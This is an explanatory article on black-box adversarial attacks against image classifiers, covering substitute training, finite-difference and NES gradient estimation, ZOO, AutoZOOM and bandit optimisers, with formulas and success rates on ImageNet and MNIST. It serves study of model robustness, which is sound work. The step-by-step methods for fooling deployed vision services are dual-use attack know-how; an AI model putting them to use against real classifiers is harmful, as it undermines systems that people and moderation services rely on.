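# Black-box adversarial attacks on image classifiers and how their success compares with white-box attacks

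## What black-box attacks are and how their success is measured

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that an image classifier mislabels it. In a white-box attack, the attacker can compute the classifier's gradients, which show how its output responds to a small change in each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither the gradients nor the weights needed to compute them. The attacker can instead query the classifier with images and learn from its outputs, or develop the change on a different model, called a surrogate, and rely on it to make the target mislabel the image too.

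Both kinds of attack on deep networks build on one early result. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered ordinary pictures so that AlexNet, an early deep network for photographs, labeled them as ostriches. The changes averaged 0.0065 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in a digital image. They also found that many altered images fooled other networks, and transfer attacks rely on this.

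Most comparisons of attacks use ImageNet, a database of more than 14 million colour images in about 20,000 categories (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021, *Back in Black*). The standard classifiers choose among 1,000 of those categories. The Inception, ResNet and VGG families of classifiers are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image and combine local patterns into larger ones. VGG stacks its filters in a plain sequence, ResNet adds shortcuts that carry a layer's input past that layer, and Inception runs filters of several sizes side by side. Vision transformers instead cut the image into patches and compute how strongly each patch should draw on the others.

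### The attack as an optimisation problem

A classifier learns by reducing a loss L(x, y), a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the true label y of an image x. The attacker leaves the classifier alone and raises the loss by changing the image. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, write the problem in one line:

maximise L(x′, y) over all images x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

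Here x′ is the changed image, ε is the perturbation budget, and p sets the norm used to measure the change. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label lowers the loss for that label instead. Szegedy and colleagues had searched for the smallest change that produces a chosen label, rather than fixing a budget in advance, and many attacks that use only the model's predicted labels still minimize the change.

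The ℓ∞ norm of a change is its largest entry in absolute value, so an ℓ∞ budget of ε lets the attacker change every pixel value (each of the three colour intensities of each pixel) by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an ℓ2 budget limits the overall size of the change, which the attacker can spread across many pixel values or concentrate in a few.

Most work on ImageNet uses one of two ℓ∞ budgets. Papers on query attacks mostly use 0.05 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and papers on transfer attacks mostly use 16 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image, which is about 0.063 on the same scale. Transfer attacks can therefore usually change each pixel by about a quarter more.

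Success rates under an ℓ2 budget cannot be converted into success rates under an ℓ∞ budget, because the two budgets allow different changes to an image. Several attacks in Mahmood and Rathbun's compilation use an ℓ2 budget of 5. The Inception v3 network takes an image of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 values. An ℓ2 budget of 5 spread evenly over these values allows a change of about 0.01 to each, while a change of 0.05 to every value would have an ℓ2 length of about 26. But the same ℓ2 budget would let an attacker switch 25 values all the way from 0 to 1, which an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 does not allow.

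### Why a gradient makes the attack easy

The gradient ∇ₓL is how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases. An attacker with full access to the network can compute it with one forward and one backward pass. With access only to the outputs, the attacker would have to change each pixel value slightly, one at a time, to get the same information.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, uses only the signs in the list:

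x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Every input value moves by the full budget, ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect with a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of n inputs. If the weights have average size m, these changes shift the output by εmn, so the shift grows with the number of inputs even when the budget is fixed. For a linear model with as many inputs as Inception v3 (268,203) and ε = 0.05, the shift is about 13,400 times the average weight size. The gradient gives the signs that make the changes add up. With random signs, they would mostly cancel, and if all the weights had equal size, the typical shift would be only about 26 times that size, some 500 times smaller.

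Deep networks are not linear, though Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough for the method to work. One step still leaves a good deal of vulnerability undiscovered, as *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes, because the gradient describes the loss accurately only near the image where the attacker computed it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

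xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

The step size is α, and Π brings the image back into the allowed region. Under an ℓ∞ budget, Π clips each value to within ε of the original. Under an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to unit length, and Π shrinks the total change to length ε if it is longer.

Repeating the FGSM step makes a large difference to its success rate. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran untargeted white-box attacks on a ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet images and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. FGSM succeeded on 49.2% of the images, while ten steps of the iterated form (PGD started from the original image) succeeded on 99.6%.

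PGD became the standard white-box benchmark largely through *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). On two sets of small images, they started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points with nearly the same loss. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The evidence is experimental, and they grant that there could be isolated points with much higher loss that gradient steps do not reach.

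On ImageNet, the white-box success rate used as a baseline is close to 100%. In *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, Moon, An and Song (2019) ran PGD, a white-box attack, against Inception v3 on images the network had classified correctly. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, 20 steps produced a wrong label for 99.9% of 10,000 images, and 200 steps produced a specific wrong label, chosen at random beforehand, for all of 1,000 images. With a budget of only 0.01, the untargeted attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time.

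Moon and colleagues present PGD as an upper bound on the success of black-box attacks. This held in their ImageNet tests, but not when they attacked a network that classified the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 set and had been hardened by adversarial training, that is, by training on adversarial examples. In untargeted attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, twenty steps of PGD succeeded on 47.2% of 1,000 images. Their own black-box attack, with up to 20,000 queries per image, succeeded on 48.0%, a difference of only eight images.

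### Levels of access

There are several grades of access between full gradients and no contact at all. An attacker who receives a score for every class can tell whether a trial change has raised the loss, even slightly. With top-k scores, the attacker sees only the k most likely classes, which usually don't include a chosen target class at the start. With labels only, most trial changes leave the predicted label the same, and the attacker learns something new only near the decision boundary, where the label changes. An attacker with no queries sends the target only the finished image.

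Commercial services have offered several of these levels of access. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) cite Google Cloud Vision, which returned scores for a few top classes, and Google Photos, which attached labels without scores. They attacked Inception v3 at three levels of access. The table shows their results beside the white-box figure from Moon and colleagues. All the attacks were targeted, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05.

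| Access to the target | What the attacker receives | Targeted success | Typical effort per image | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradients | Weights, and so any gradient | 100% | 200 gradient steps | Moon and colleagues |
| All scores | A probability for every class | 99.2% | 11,550 queries (median) | Ilyas and colleagues |
| Top score only (k = 1) | The top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 queries (median) | Ilyas and colleagues |
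| Label only | The top label | 90% | 2.7 million queries (median) | Ilyas and colleagues |

The label-only figure is based on 100 images and the others on 1,000. The attack with all scores stopped after a million queries, and the label-only attack evidently had a higher cap. Limiting the attacker to the label instead of all scores lowered success by about nine percentage points but raised the median number of queries more than two hundredfold. Queries can also cost money. One image-moderation service charged $2.40 per thousand at the time, so the median label-only attack would cost about $6,500 per image.

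Sources differ on whether an attack is black-box if the attacker cannot query the target but owns a model trained on the same data. This attacker can compute exact gradients, but for their own model rather than the target. Ilyas and colleagues define black-box access as query access in their paper on limited queries, which would exclude this case. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) include it in *SoK*, where their classification of 164 black-box attacks has a separate column for attackers without interactive access. They find that research has explored surrogates with the target's own kind of training data more than any other setting. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) also treats an attacker as black-box if they train a local model on a large data set and attack that model first.

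The wider usage is more practical because anyone can check whether an attack uses the target's own gradients. Under this usage, a surrogate attack becomes white-box if the target's owner has deployed a publicly available network and the attacker downloads the same file, because the surrogate's gradients are then the target's gradients. In tests by Wang and colleagues, images made using ResNet-50's gradients fooled ResNet-50 in 99.6% of cases. The same images fooled a VGG-16 network in 36.5% of cases, without any queries to that network to make them.

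Attackers still benefit considerably from a surrogate that shares the target's training data. Szegedy and colleagues trained two small networks with different layer sizes on one half of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a third network on the other half. They built adversarial examples for each network and enlarged the changes to a root-mean-square size of 0.1 per pixel. Between the two networks trained on the same half, the examples caused errors on 96% to 98% of images. Between networks trained on different halves, they caused errors on 22% to 50%, while random noise of the same size caused errors on less than 3%. A no-query success rate should therefore be reported with the data used to train the surrogate.

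### Training a substitute from the target's answers

Attackers who lack both the target and its training data can use queries to make a surrogate. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, a paper that appeared at a conference in 2017, showed how to do this with labels alone. Their attacker starts from a small set of images, asks the target to label them, and trains a local network, the substitute, on the answers. The attacker then makes new images at the places where more labels would help most. For each image x in the set, the new image is

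x + λ · sign(J(x))

where J(x) is the gradient of the substitute's output for the label that the target gave, and λ is a step size, 0.1 in the main experiment. The step moves along directions in which the substitute's output varies, where it most needs the target's answers. The target labels the new images, the attacker retrains, and the set doubles with each round. Plain random noise had not worked as a source of queries: substitutes trained on noisy images failed to learn from the target's labels. Once training ends, the attacker runs FGSM on the substitute and sends the results to the target.

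Papernot and colleagues tested this on a digit classifier whose design they did not know, which MetaMind had trained automatically on MNIST images they uploaded. They started with 100 digits drawn by hand on a laptop trackpad, doubled the set six times to get 6,400 labelled images, and trained a substitute on them. It classified 67% of test digits correctly, compared with roughly 95% for the target. In an untargeted attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the target still mislabelled 78.72% of the adversarial examples. The rate was 84.24% when the substitute started from 150 MNIST images instead. The attack worked despite the substitute's low accuracy because the substitute only has to imitate the target's decision boundaries.

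Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow extended the method beyond neural networks in *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016). They trained logistic regression substitutes, a much simpler kind of model, with 800 queries each. Classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google then mislabelled 96.19% and 88.94% of the adversarial images made with these substitutes.

These rates do not carry over to ImageNet. A budget of 0.3 is six times the 0.05 usually used there, and people can still read a digit after changes that would spoil a photograph. MNIST also has only 10 classes, compared with ImageNet's 1,000. According to Ilyas and colleagues in the limited-queries paper, earlier targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers, using substitutes or pixel-by-pixel gradient estimates, needed on the order of millions of queries. One advantage of a substitute, as *Prior Convictions* points out, is that the attacker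 can train it once and then use it to attack any number of images. Researchers developing later transfer attacks mostly start from ready-made surrogates and work on making the changes transfer better.

### Counting successes

An untargeted attack succeeds when the target gives any wrong label, and a targeted attack only when it gives the label the attacker chose. In a targeted test, an image that ends up with some other wrong label counts as a failure. Mahmood and Rathbun give the fullest definition of the attack success rate. They take the images that the target classifies correctly to begin with, and count the share for which the attack returns an image that

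- receives a wrong label (or, in a targeted attack, the chosen one),
- lies within the perturbation budget ε, and
- took no more queries than a fixed query budget q.

The failure rate is 100% minus the success rate. Papers often leave out one of these conditions, which can make a weak attack look better than a strong one.

The success rate also depends on which images researchers count. The Inception v3 network in the limited-queries paper classified 78% of images correctly, so if a researcher counted every image in an untargeted test against it, an attack that changed nothing would score 22%. Moon and colleagues avoid this by discarding images that the network already misclassifies. Wang and colleagues divide by the number of adversarial images, whether or not the target had classified the originals correctly. Counting misclassified images inflates targeted success rates much less, since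 a network rarely gives an unchanged image the chosen label.

The query limit can affect an attack's success rate more than whether the attack is targeted. NES, an attack that estimates the gradient from the classifier's scores on randomly altered copies of an image, reached 99.2% targeted success with up to a million queries per image. *Prior Convictions* tested NES on the easier untargeted goal, with the same network and the same ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 0.05, but stopped it at 10,000 queries, and it failed on 22.2% of images. The median targeted attack had taken 11,550 queries, so a limit of 10,000 would have pushed the targeted success rate below one half.

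Average query counts need similar care because they usually cover only successful attacks. An attack that succeeds on hard images can therefore have a higher average than one that fails on them. In the same untargeted test, one of the new attacks in *Prior Convictions* averaged 1,781 queries, against 1,735 for NES. But it failed on only 11.6% of images, about half as many as NES, and it averaged 1,214 queries on the images where NES had succeeded.

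## Estimating gradients from a classifier's scores

An attacker who sees a classifier's scores can compute the loss for each image they submit. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label, while a targeted attack uses the probability of the chosen label instead. The attacker still lacks the gradient of the loss, which PGD needs at every step. According to *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026), score-based attacks commonly either estimate the gradient or search at random without one. To estimate the gradient, an attack compares loss values at nearby images. It then uses the estimate where a white-box attack would use the true gradient.

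### Finite differences

Let v be a direction, meaning a list of d numbers that sets how much to change each of the image's d pixel values. If the attacker moves the image x a small distance δ along v, the loss becomes

L(x + δv) = L(x) + δ⟨∇L(x), v⟩ + terms of order δ²

The inner product ⟨∇L(x), v⟩ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. It is the directional derivative, the rate at which the loss changes along v. Dropping the last terms and rearranging gives the finite-difference estimate:

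⟨∇L(x), v⟩ ≈ (L(x + δv) − L(x)) / δ

The one-sided difference, (L(x + δv) − L(x)) / δ, estimates the slope of the loss L at image x in the direction v. It takes two queries, and its error shrinks in proportion to δ. The symmetric version, (L(x + δv) − L(x − δv)) / 2δ, also takes two queries, but its error shrinks in proportion to δ² because the second-order terms in the numerator cancel. δ cannot be too small, because dividing by it magnifies any rounding in the scores.

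To estimate the whole gradient, the attacker sets v to e₁, then e₂, and so on, where eᵢ changes only the i-th pixel value. Each directional derivative is then one entry of the gradient. The one-sided version needs d + 1 queries because all d estimates share the value L(x). For Inception v3, Ilyas and colleagues calculate in *Prior Convictions* that this is 268,204 queries per gradient. The symmetric version needs 536,406. Twenty steps of PGD would take about 5.4 million queries per image, even with the one-sided version.

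### ZOO: updating a few pixels at a time

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, made finite differences workable on ImageNet by never estimating a full gradient. ZOO stands for zeroth-order optimisation, which uses a function's values but not its derivatives. The attack has no fixed perturbation budget. It minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′)

where the first term keeps the change small and the second measures how far the attack is from success. For a target label t,

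f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ log pᵢ(x′) − log pₜ(x′), 0 )

Here pᵢ is the probability of label i, so f reaches zero once the target is the most likely label. The constant c balances the two terms. Chen and colleagues adapted this objective from a strong white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner, which uses the network's internal scores instead of log probabilities. They found the logarithm essential because a trained network often gives nearly all the probability to one class.

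At each iteration, ZOO picks 128 pixel values at random, estimates the derivative for each one with a symmetric difference, and updates only those values. The image therefore starts to change after 256 queries instead of 536,406. Three other devices reduce the work on large images:

- The attack optimises a small pattern, for instance 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, and enlarges it to the size of the image. This leaves 3,072 values to adjust instead of 268,203.
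- If progress stalls, a hierarchical version moves to a finer pattern of 64 by 64 pixels and later to 128 by 128.
- In the finer patterns, the attack samples more often from regions where the pixel values have already changed most, which tend to lie near the main object.

In the untargeted ImageNet test, Chen and colleagues attacked Inception v3 on 150 images it had classified correctly. They used the 32 by 32 pattern and at most 1,500 iterations, or 384,000 queries. ZOO succeeded on 88.9% of images, compared with 100% for Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. ZOO's changes had an average ℓ2 length of 1.20, about three times the white-box figure of 0.37.

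The gap probably comes more from the query limit and the coarse pattern than from errors in the estimated derivatives. On the small images of CIFAR-10, where ZOO adjusted the pixels directly, it matched the white-box attack's 100% untargeted success rate with changes only about 11% larger.

Chen and colleagues ran their targeted ImageNet test on a single image, a bagel on which the untargeted attack had failed. The target label was "grand piano", which started with a probability of 0.0006%. With all three techniques, ZOO first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. Without the hierarchical scheme, it did not succeed within 20,000 iterations. It still succeeded without the preference for important regions, but took about 2,000 more iterations. The test is too small to estimate a success rate, but it shows that a restricted attack space may contain no solution that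 the attack can find.

### Natural evolution strategies

A query can also test a change to every pixel value at once. In their paper on limited queries, Ilyas and colleagues did this with natural evolution strategies (NES), a general method of optimisation without derivatives. Let F(x) be the quantity the attacker wants to raise, such as the probability of the target label. NES replaces F(x) with its average over a cloud of noisy copies of the image:

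J(x) = E[F(θ)], where θ = x + σu

Each entry of u is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets the width of the cloud. If π(θ | x) is the probability density of the copies, then

∇J(x) = ∫ F(θ) ∇ₓπ(θ | x) dθ = E[F(θ) ∇ₓ log π(θ | x)] = (1/σ) E[F(x + σu) u]

The second equality holds because ∇π = π∇log π. The third holds because, for this density, ∇ₓ log π equals (θ − x)/σ², which is u/σ. The last expression contains no derivative of F, so the attacker can approximate it by querying noisy copies of the image, multiplying each score by the noise added to that copy, and averaging.

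Used directly, this average is very noisy. Each term includes F(x)u/σ, which tells the attacker nothing about the gradient and cancels only over many samples. If F(x) is 0.5 and σ is 0.001, this useless part is 500 times u. Ilyas and colleagues remove it by pairing each u with −u:

ĝ = (1/2nσ) Σᵢ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ

*Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work, points out that this is a finite-difference method. The bracket divided by 2σ is a symmetric estimate of the directional derivative along uᵢ, so ĝ is approximately the average of ⟨∇F, uᵢ⟩uᵢ. Each random direction, or probe, has a weight equal to the slope along it. Averaging these weighted probes over all possible directions gives the true gradient.

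Suppose an image has only two pixel values and the gradient of F is (3, −1). The slope along the probe (1, 1) is 3 − 1 = 2, so this probe gives the estimate 2 · (1, 1) = (2, 2). The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the gradient is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, which is 4/(√8 · √10), or about 0.45. The estimate has the wrong sign for the second pixel, but a small step along it still raises F. The slope along a second probe, (1, −1), is 3 + 1 = 4, which gives the estimate (4, −4). The average of the two estimates is (3, −1), the true gradient.

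The recovery is exact because the two probes are at right angles and have equal length. Random probes in a space of 268,203 dimensions come close to this, since the cosine between two of them is typically about 0.002.

The full attack repeats these steps:

1. Draw n random probes u₁, …, uₙ.
2. For each probe, query x + σuᵢ and x − σuᵢ, and multiply the difference in score by uᵢ.
3. Add up the results and divide by 2nσ to get ĝ.
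4. Take one PGD step of size η with ĝ in place of the gradient, and return to step 1 unless the attack has succeeded.

In their ImageNet test, Ilyas and colleagues used 50 noisy copies (25 pairs) per estimate, with σ = 0.001 and η = 0.01. The targeted attack on Inception v3 reached the 99.2% success rate given earlier for attackers who see all scores. It used a median of 11,550 queries (231 steps), about 4% of the number needed to estimate a single gradient one coordinate at a time.

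The earlier version reports the same success rate with a mean of 24,780 queries, more than twice the median, so a minority of hard images accounted for much of the total. With the same ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and cap of one million queries per image, the targeted attack on a CIFAR-10 network succeeded on 99.6% of 1,000 images with a mean of 4,910 queries. The ImageNet attack needed about five times as many queries on average for images with 87 times as many pixel values, though the two networks also differ in design and number of classes.

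The estimator works for any quantity the attacker can compute from scores. Ilyas and colleagues used it to raise the average probability of a target label over random rotations of up to 30 degrees. The classifier gave the target label to an average of 95.7% of the rotated copies in a test on ten images with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. The attack used a mean of 3.78 million queries per image.

The small σ limits the attack outside the laboratory. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step in an 8-bit image, so if the attacker had to send ordinary image files, rounding would erase about 95% of the pixel changes in the first probes. Such an attacker needs a larger σ, which makes the estimate of the slope less local.

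### Random probes against single pixels

The success of NES cannot be set directly against that of ZOO, since NES works within an ℓ∞ budget and ZOO minimises the ℓ2 change. A cleaner comparison comes from Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018), in *AutoZOOM*, who kept ZOO's objective and replaced its pixel-by-pixel derivatives with random probes. Their estimate from one probe is

g = b · [(f(x + βu) − f(x)) / β] · u

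where f is now the whole objective, u is a random direction of length 1, β is the distance moved and b is a scaling factor. Until the attack first succeeds, AutoZOOM uses one probe per step, which costs two queries. After that it can average several probes to shrink the change.

Tu and colleagues ran two targeted attacks, ZOO and AutoZOOM, against Inception v3, using 50 images that it had classified correctly. Both attacks adjusted a small pattern with about 1.15% as many values as the image, then enlarged it by simple resizing or with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild images. ZOO could make up to about 5.1 million queries and AutoZOOM up to 200,000.

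| Attack | How the pattern is enlarged | Targeted success | Mean queries to first success | Mean ℓ2 change per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Resizing | 76% | 2,226,405 | 0.000043 |
| ZOO | Autoencoder | 92% | 1,588,920 | 0.000172 |
| AutoZOOM | Resizing | 100% | 14,229 | 0.000126 |
| AutoZOOM | Autoencoder | 100% | 13,525 | 0.000136 |

With resizing, random probes reduced the mean number of queries by a factor of about 156. The first successful images had changes about three times as large as ZOO's, so part of the saving came from accepting a more visible change. With the autoencoder, random probes also produced the smaller changes, and they still used over 100 times fewer queries.

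### Why a poor estimate is enough

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues tested how much of the gradient an attack needs. They applied one FGSM step with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 to 1,000 random ImageNet images, using the correct gradient sign for only some of the pixel values and random signs for the rest. With the correct sign for a randomly chosen 20% of pixel values, the attack made the classifier mislabel more than 60% of the images. Some of these errors may not be due to the attack, since a network such as Inception v3 mislabels about 22% of unaltered images.

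Half of the random signs match the gradient by chance, so about 60% of all signs in this experiment are right and 40% are wrong. In a linear model, the wrong signs cancel part of the effect of the right ones, leaving the step with a fifth of its full effect. With equal weights and as many inputs as Inception v3, that is still about a hundred times the typical effect of entirely random signs.

NES falls well short of 20% in a single step. Its accuracy follows from a short calculation. Suppose k probes, all at right angles, measure the gradient g along k of the d available directions. Because the probes are random, each direction holds on average 1/d of the gradient's squared length. The k measured directions together hold k/d of it, and the part of g that the attacker has recovered has a length of about √(k/d) times that of g. The cosine between this part and g is the same ratio:

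cosine ≈ √(k/d)

For 100 probes on Inception v3, the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients is √(100/268,203), or about 0.02, which corresponds to an angle of 89 degrees. If all entries of the gradient had the same size, the estimate would have the right sign for only about 50.8% of pixel values. To match the 60% in the experiment, NES would need roughly 17,000 probes in one step.

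The attack can still succeed because it takes many steps. Errors in different steps are independent and largely cancel, while the small component along the gradient adds up. The median NES attack used 231 steps of 25 pairs, or 5,775 probes. If the gradient stayed constant, pooling these probes would give an estimate with a cosine of about 0.15 to the true gradient and the right sign for about 56% of pixel values. This is equivalent to setting 12% of the signs correctly and leaving the rest to chance. The gradient does change as the image moves, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it brings the attack within range of the experiment.

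Many rough gradient estimates are more useful than a few accurate ones, because the cosine between the estimated and true gradients grows only with the square root of the number of probes. Using four times as many probes per step doubles the cosine, but the same queries would be enough for four steps. AutoZOOM uses the minimum of one probe per step.

Measuring 100 randomly chosen pixels exactly would give the same typical cosine of 0.02, because those pixels also hold 100/d of the gradient's squared length on average. Under an ℓ∞ budget, measuring 100 pixels gives the attacker the correct direction for those pixels and no information about the others, while 100 random probes give a slightly better than even guess for every pixel. In the linear model with equal weights, a step based on these guesses has about 1.5% of the effect of a step with all the correct signs, compared with about 0.04%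 for a step on the 100 measured pixels.

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026), which applies random probes to systems that read text in images, notes that the number of queries per step does not depend on the size of the image. However, each estimate becomes less accurate as d, the number of values being perturbed, grows, which is a reason to attack through a small pattern. With 3,072 values instead of 268,203, a single probe has a typical cosine of 0.018 with the gradient in the smaller space, about as good as 100 probes over the full image. When Tu and colleagues ran AutoZOOM on ImageNet without the smaller space, it did not succeed within 200,000 queries.

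An estimate's cosine with the true gradient is a better guide to its quality than its mean squared error. Tu and colleagues prove a bound on this error that, with few probes and a well-chosen b, is about four times the gradient's squared length. An estimate of zero for every pixel would have an error equal to the squared length, but it would give the attacker no direction to move in. Later work, such as *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025), also uses this cosine to measure the quality of an estimate.

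### The gradient-estimation problem and least squares

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues treat gradient estimation as a problem in its own right. Given a limited number of loss queries, the attacker must produce a unit vector ĝ that maximizes the expected inner product E[⟨ĝ, g⟩] with the true gradient g. Since the length of g is fixed, this is equivalent to maximizing the expected cosine of the angle between ĝ and g. The attacker may choose later queries based on the results of earlier ones.

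Each finite difference along a probe aᵢ tells the attacker that ⟨aᵢ, g⟩ equals some number yᵢ, apart from a small error. With the k probes as the rows of a matrix A, the attacker knows that

Ag = y

On Inception v3 with 100 probes, this is 100 equations in 268,203 unknowns, and infinitely many gradients satisfy them. The least-squares method chooses the shortest one. Apart from a constant factor that does not affect its direction, the NES estimate is simpler:

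Least squares: ĝ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹y
NES: ĝ = Aᵀy

The extra factor (AAᵀ)⁻¹ corrects for overlap between the probes. Suppose the gradient is again (3, −1), but the probes are (1, 1) and (1, 0), which are 45 degrees apart. Their dot products with the gradient are 2 and 3. NES adds (2, 2) and (3, 0) to get (5, 2), whose cosine similarity with the true gradient is 0.76. Least squares solves the two equations and gets (3, −1) exactly. If the probes are at right angles and of equal length, the correction changes only the length of the estimate, so both methods give the same direction.

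Since random probes in high dimensions are nearly at right angles, the methods should nearly agree there too. The first theorem in *Prior Convictions* makes this precise for probes with an expected squared length of 1. With probability at least 1 − p,

⟨ĝ_LSQ, g⟩ − ⟨ĝ_NES, g⟩ ≤ O( √( (k/d) · log³(k/p) ) ) · ‖g‖²

where LSQ stands for least squares. The right side goes to zero as k/d does. Ilyas and colleagues describe the bound as informative at realistic sizes, but their own figures do not bear this out. For 300,000 dimensions they obtain 1.25‖g‖² with 100 queries and 0.5‖g‖² with 10. The difference can never exceed ‖g‖², because the first inner product is at most ‖g‖² and the second cannot be negative. The bound for 100 queries therefore rules nothing out. The one for 10 queries is hardly better, since each inner product is on average only k/d times ‖g‖², about 0.00003‖g‖².

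A direct calculation gives better support for the conclusion that correcting for overlap would gain an NES attacker almost nothing. The two inner products have the same average. The typical cosine with the gradient is √(k/d) for least squares and about √(k/(k + d + 1)) for NES, and for 100 probes on Inception v3 these differ by about 0.02%.

Two more theorems concern the accuracy of least squares itself. When there are as many probes as dimensions and the answers contain independent normal errors of equal size, least squares has the smallest variance of any estimator that is correct on average. When there are far fewer probes than dimensions, the shortest solution has the smallest variance and the smallest expected error among estimators that fit all the answers exactly. Ilyas and colleagues take this second theorem from earlier work on statistics. They base their claim that NES is essentially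 optimal on both theorems and the near-equivalence of NES and least squares.

Compressed sensing could get around this limit. It can recover a long list of numbers from few measurements if most of the list is close to zero in some known representation. Ilyas and colleagues looked for such a representation of Inception v3's gradients on 5,000 images. They tried individual pixels, wavelets (small wave patterns at several scales) and directions fitted to the data by principal component analysis. None of the three concentrated the gradient in a small share of the entries, though another representation might.

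The optimality claim assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the gradient beforehand. With 100 probes on Inception v3, 268,103 directions remain unmeasured, and least squares sets the gradient to zero along all of them. An attacker with no other information cannot improve on this, because a guess along any unmeasured direction is as likely to be wrong as right. Such an attacker also has no reason to probe one direction rather than another. Ilyas and colleagues reject the assumption for images, where an attacker has useful prior information, and *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019) also drops it, biasing the random probes towards a surrogate's gradient.

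## Bandit optimisers and other uses of prior knowledge about the gradient

A gradient prior is information about the target's gradient that an attacker has before querying. *Prior Convictions* adds it to the gradient-estimation problem as a condition. The attacker now looks for the unit vector ĝ that maximises

E[⟨ĝ, g⟩ | I]

where g is the true gradient and I is whatever the attacker already knows. With this knowledge, the attacker can start from a direction that already leans towards the gradient, or leave out directions along which the gradient is probably small.

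Attackers have drawn on three kinds of prior:

- gradients from earlier steps of the same attack, because the gradient changes slowly as the image moves
- gradients at neighbouring pixels, because nearby entries tend to be alike
- the gradient of a surrogate, which may point partly the same way as the target's

### What old estimates are worth

Ilyas and colleagues ran NES on 1,000 random ImageNet images and computed the true gradient at each step. Gradients at consecutive steps had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. They were still similar when the steps had an ℓ2 length of 4.0, compared with the total ℓ2 budget of 5 in the main tests.

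NES makes no use of this resemblance. It draws fresh probes at every step and discards the previous estimate. A simple model gives an idea of the loss. Suppose that gradients i steps apart have a cosine of 0.9ⁱ, and that the attacker adds up all past estimates, giving the one from i steps ago a weight of 0.9ⁱ. The useful parts of the estimates then add up to

1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3

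times that of a single estimate. The random errors are independent, so they grow only by a factor of √5.3. The cosine with the current gradient therefore rises by a factor of √5.3, or about 2.3. Without memory, the attacker would need 5.3 times as many queries per step to get the same improvement.

### Gradient estimation as a bandit problem

A bandit problem is a repeated game in which a player chooses an action each round and learns only the loss from that action. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, where a gambler who pulls one lever does not see what the others would have paid. The losses may change from round to round. The player tries to keep the average loss low, and theorists usually compare it with the average loss of the best single action in hindsight. Since one round gives so little information, a good player keeps a running record and adjusts it slightly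 each time.

Ilyas and colleagues turn gradient estimation into such a game. The action in round t is a guess g at the gradient, and the loss is

ℓₜ(g) = −⟨∇L(xₜ, y), g/‖g‖⟩

This bandit loss ℓ, which is separate from the classifier's loss L, is lowest when the guess points exactly along the true gradient. It changes between rounds because the attack alters the image. The attacker cannot compute ℓ directly, so they measure it with a finite difference along the guess. The running record, called the latent vector v, is a list of numbers that also serves as the current guess.

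Each round of the attack costs two queries:

1. Draw a random vector u with a length of about 1.
2. Form two variants of the guess, v + δu and v − δu, where δ sets how far they differ from v.
3. Query the classifier at x + τ(v + δu) and x + τ(v − δu), where τ is a small distance, and compute Δ = [L(x + τ(v + δu)) − L(x + τ(v − δu))]/(δτ) · u.
4. Use Δ to update v.
5. Move the image a small step along v, return it to the allowed region, and go back to step 1 unless the label has changed.

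The update rule in *Prior Convictions* adds an estimate of the gradient of the bandit loss, which would turn v away from the true gradient. The formula for Δ above uses the opposite sign so that the update lowers the loss.

If L were exactly linear near the image, the terms in v would cancel and Δ would equal 2⟨∇L(x), u⟩u. Apart from a constant factor, this is the NES estimate from one pair of queries, and on Inception v3 its typical cosine with the gradient is only 0.002. The bandit attack does better mainly because v accumulates information from earlier queries. In the ℓ∞ test, NES used 100 queries per step, so a limit of 10,000 queries allowed at most 100 steps. Within the same limit, the bandit attack could update v and move the image 5,000 times.

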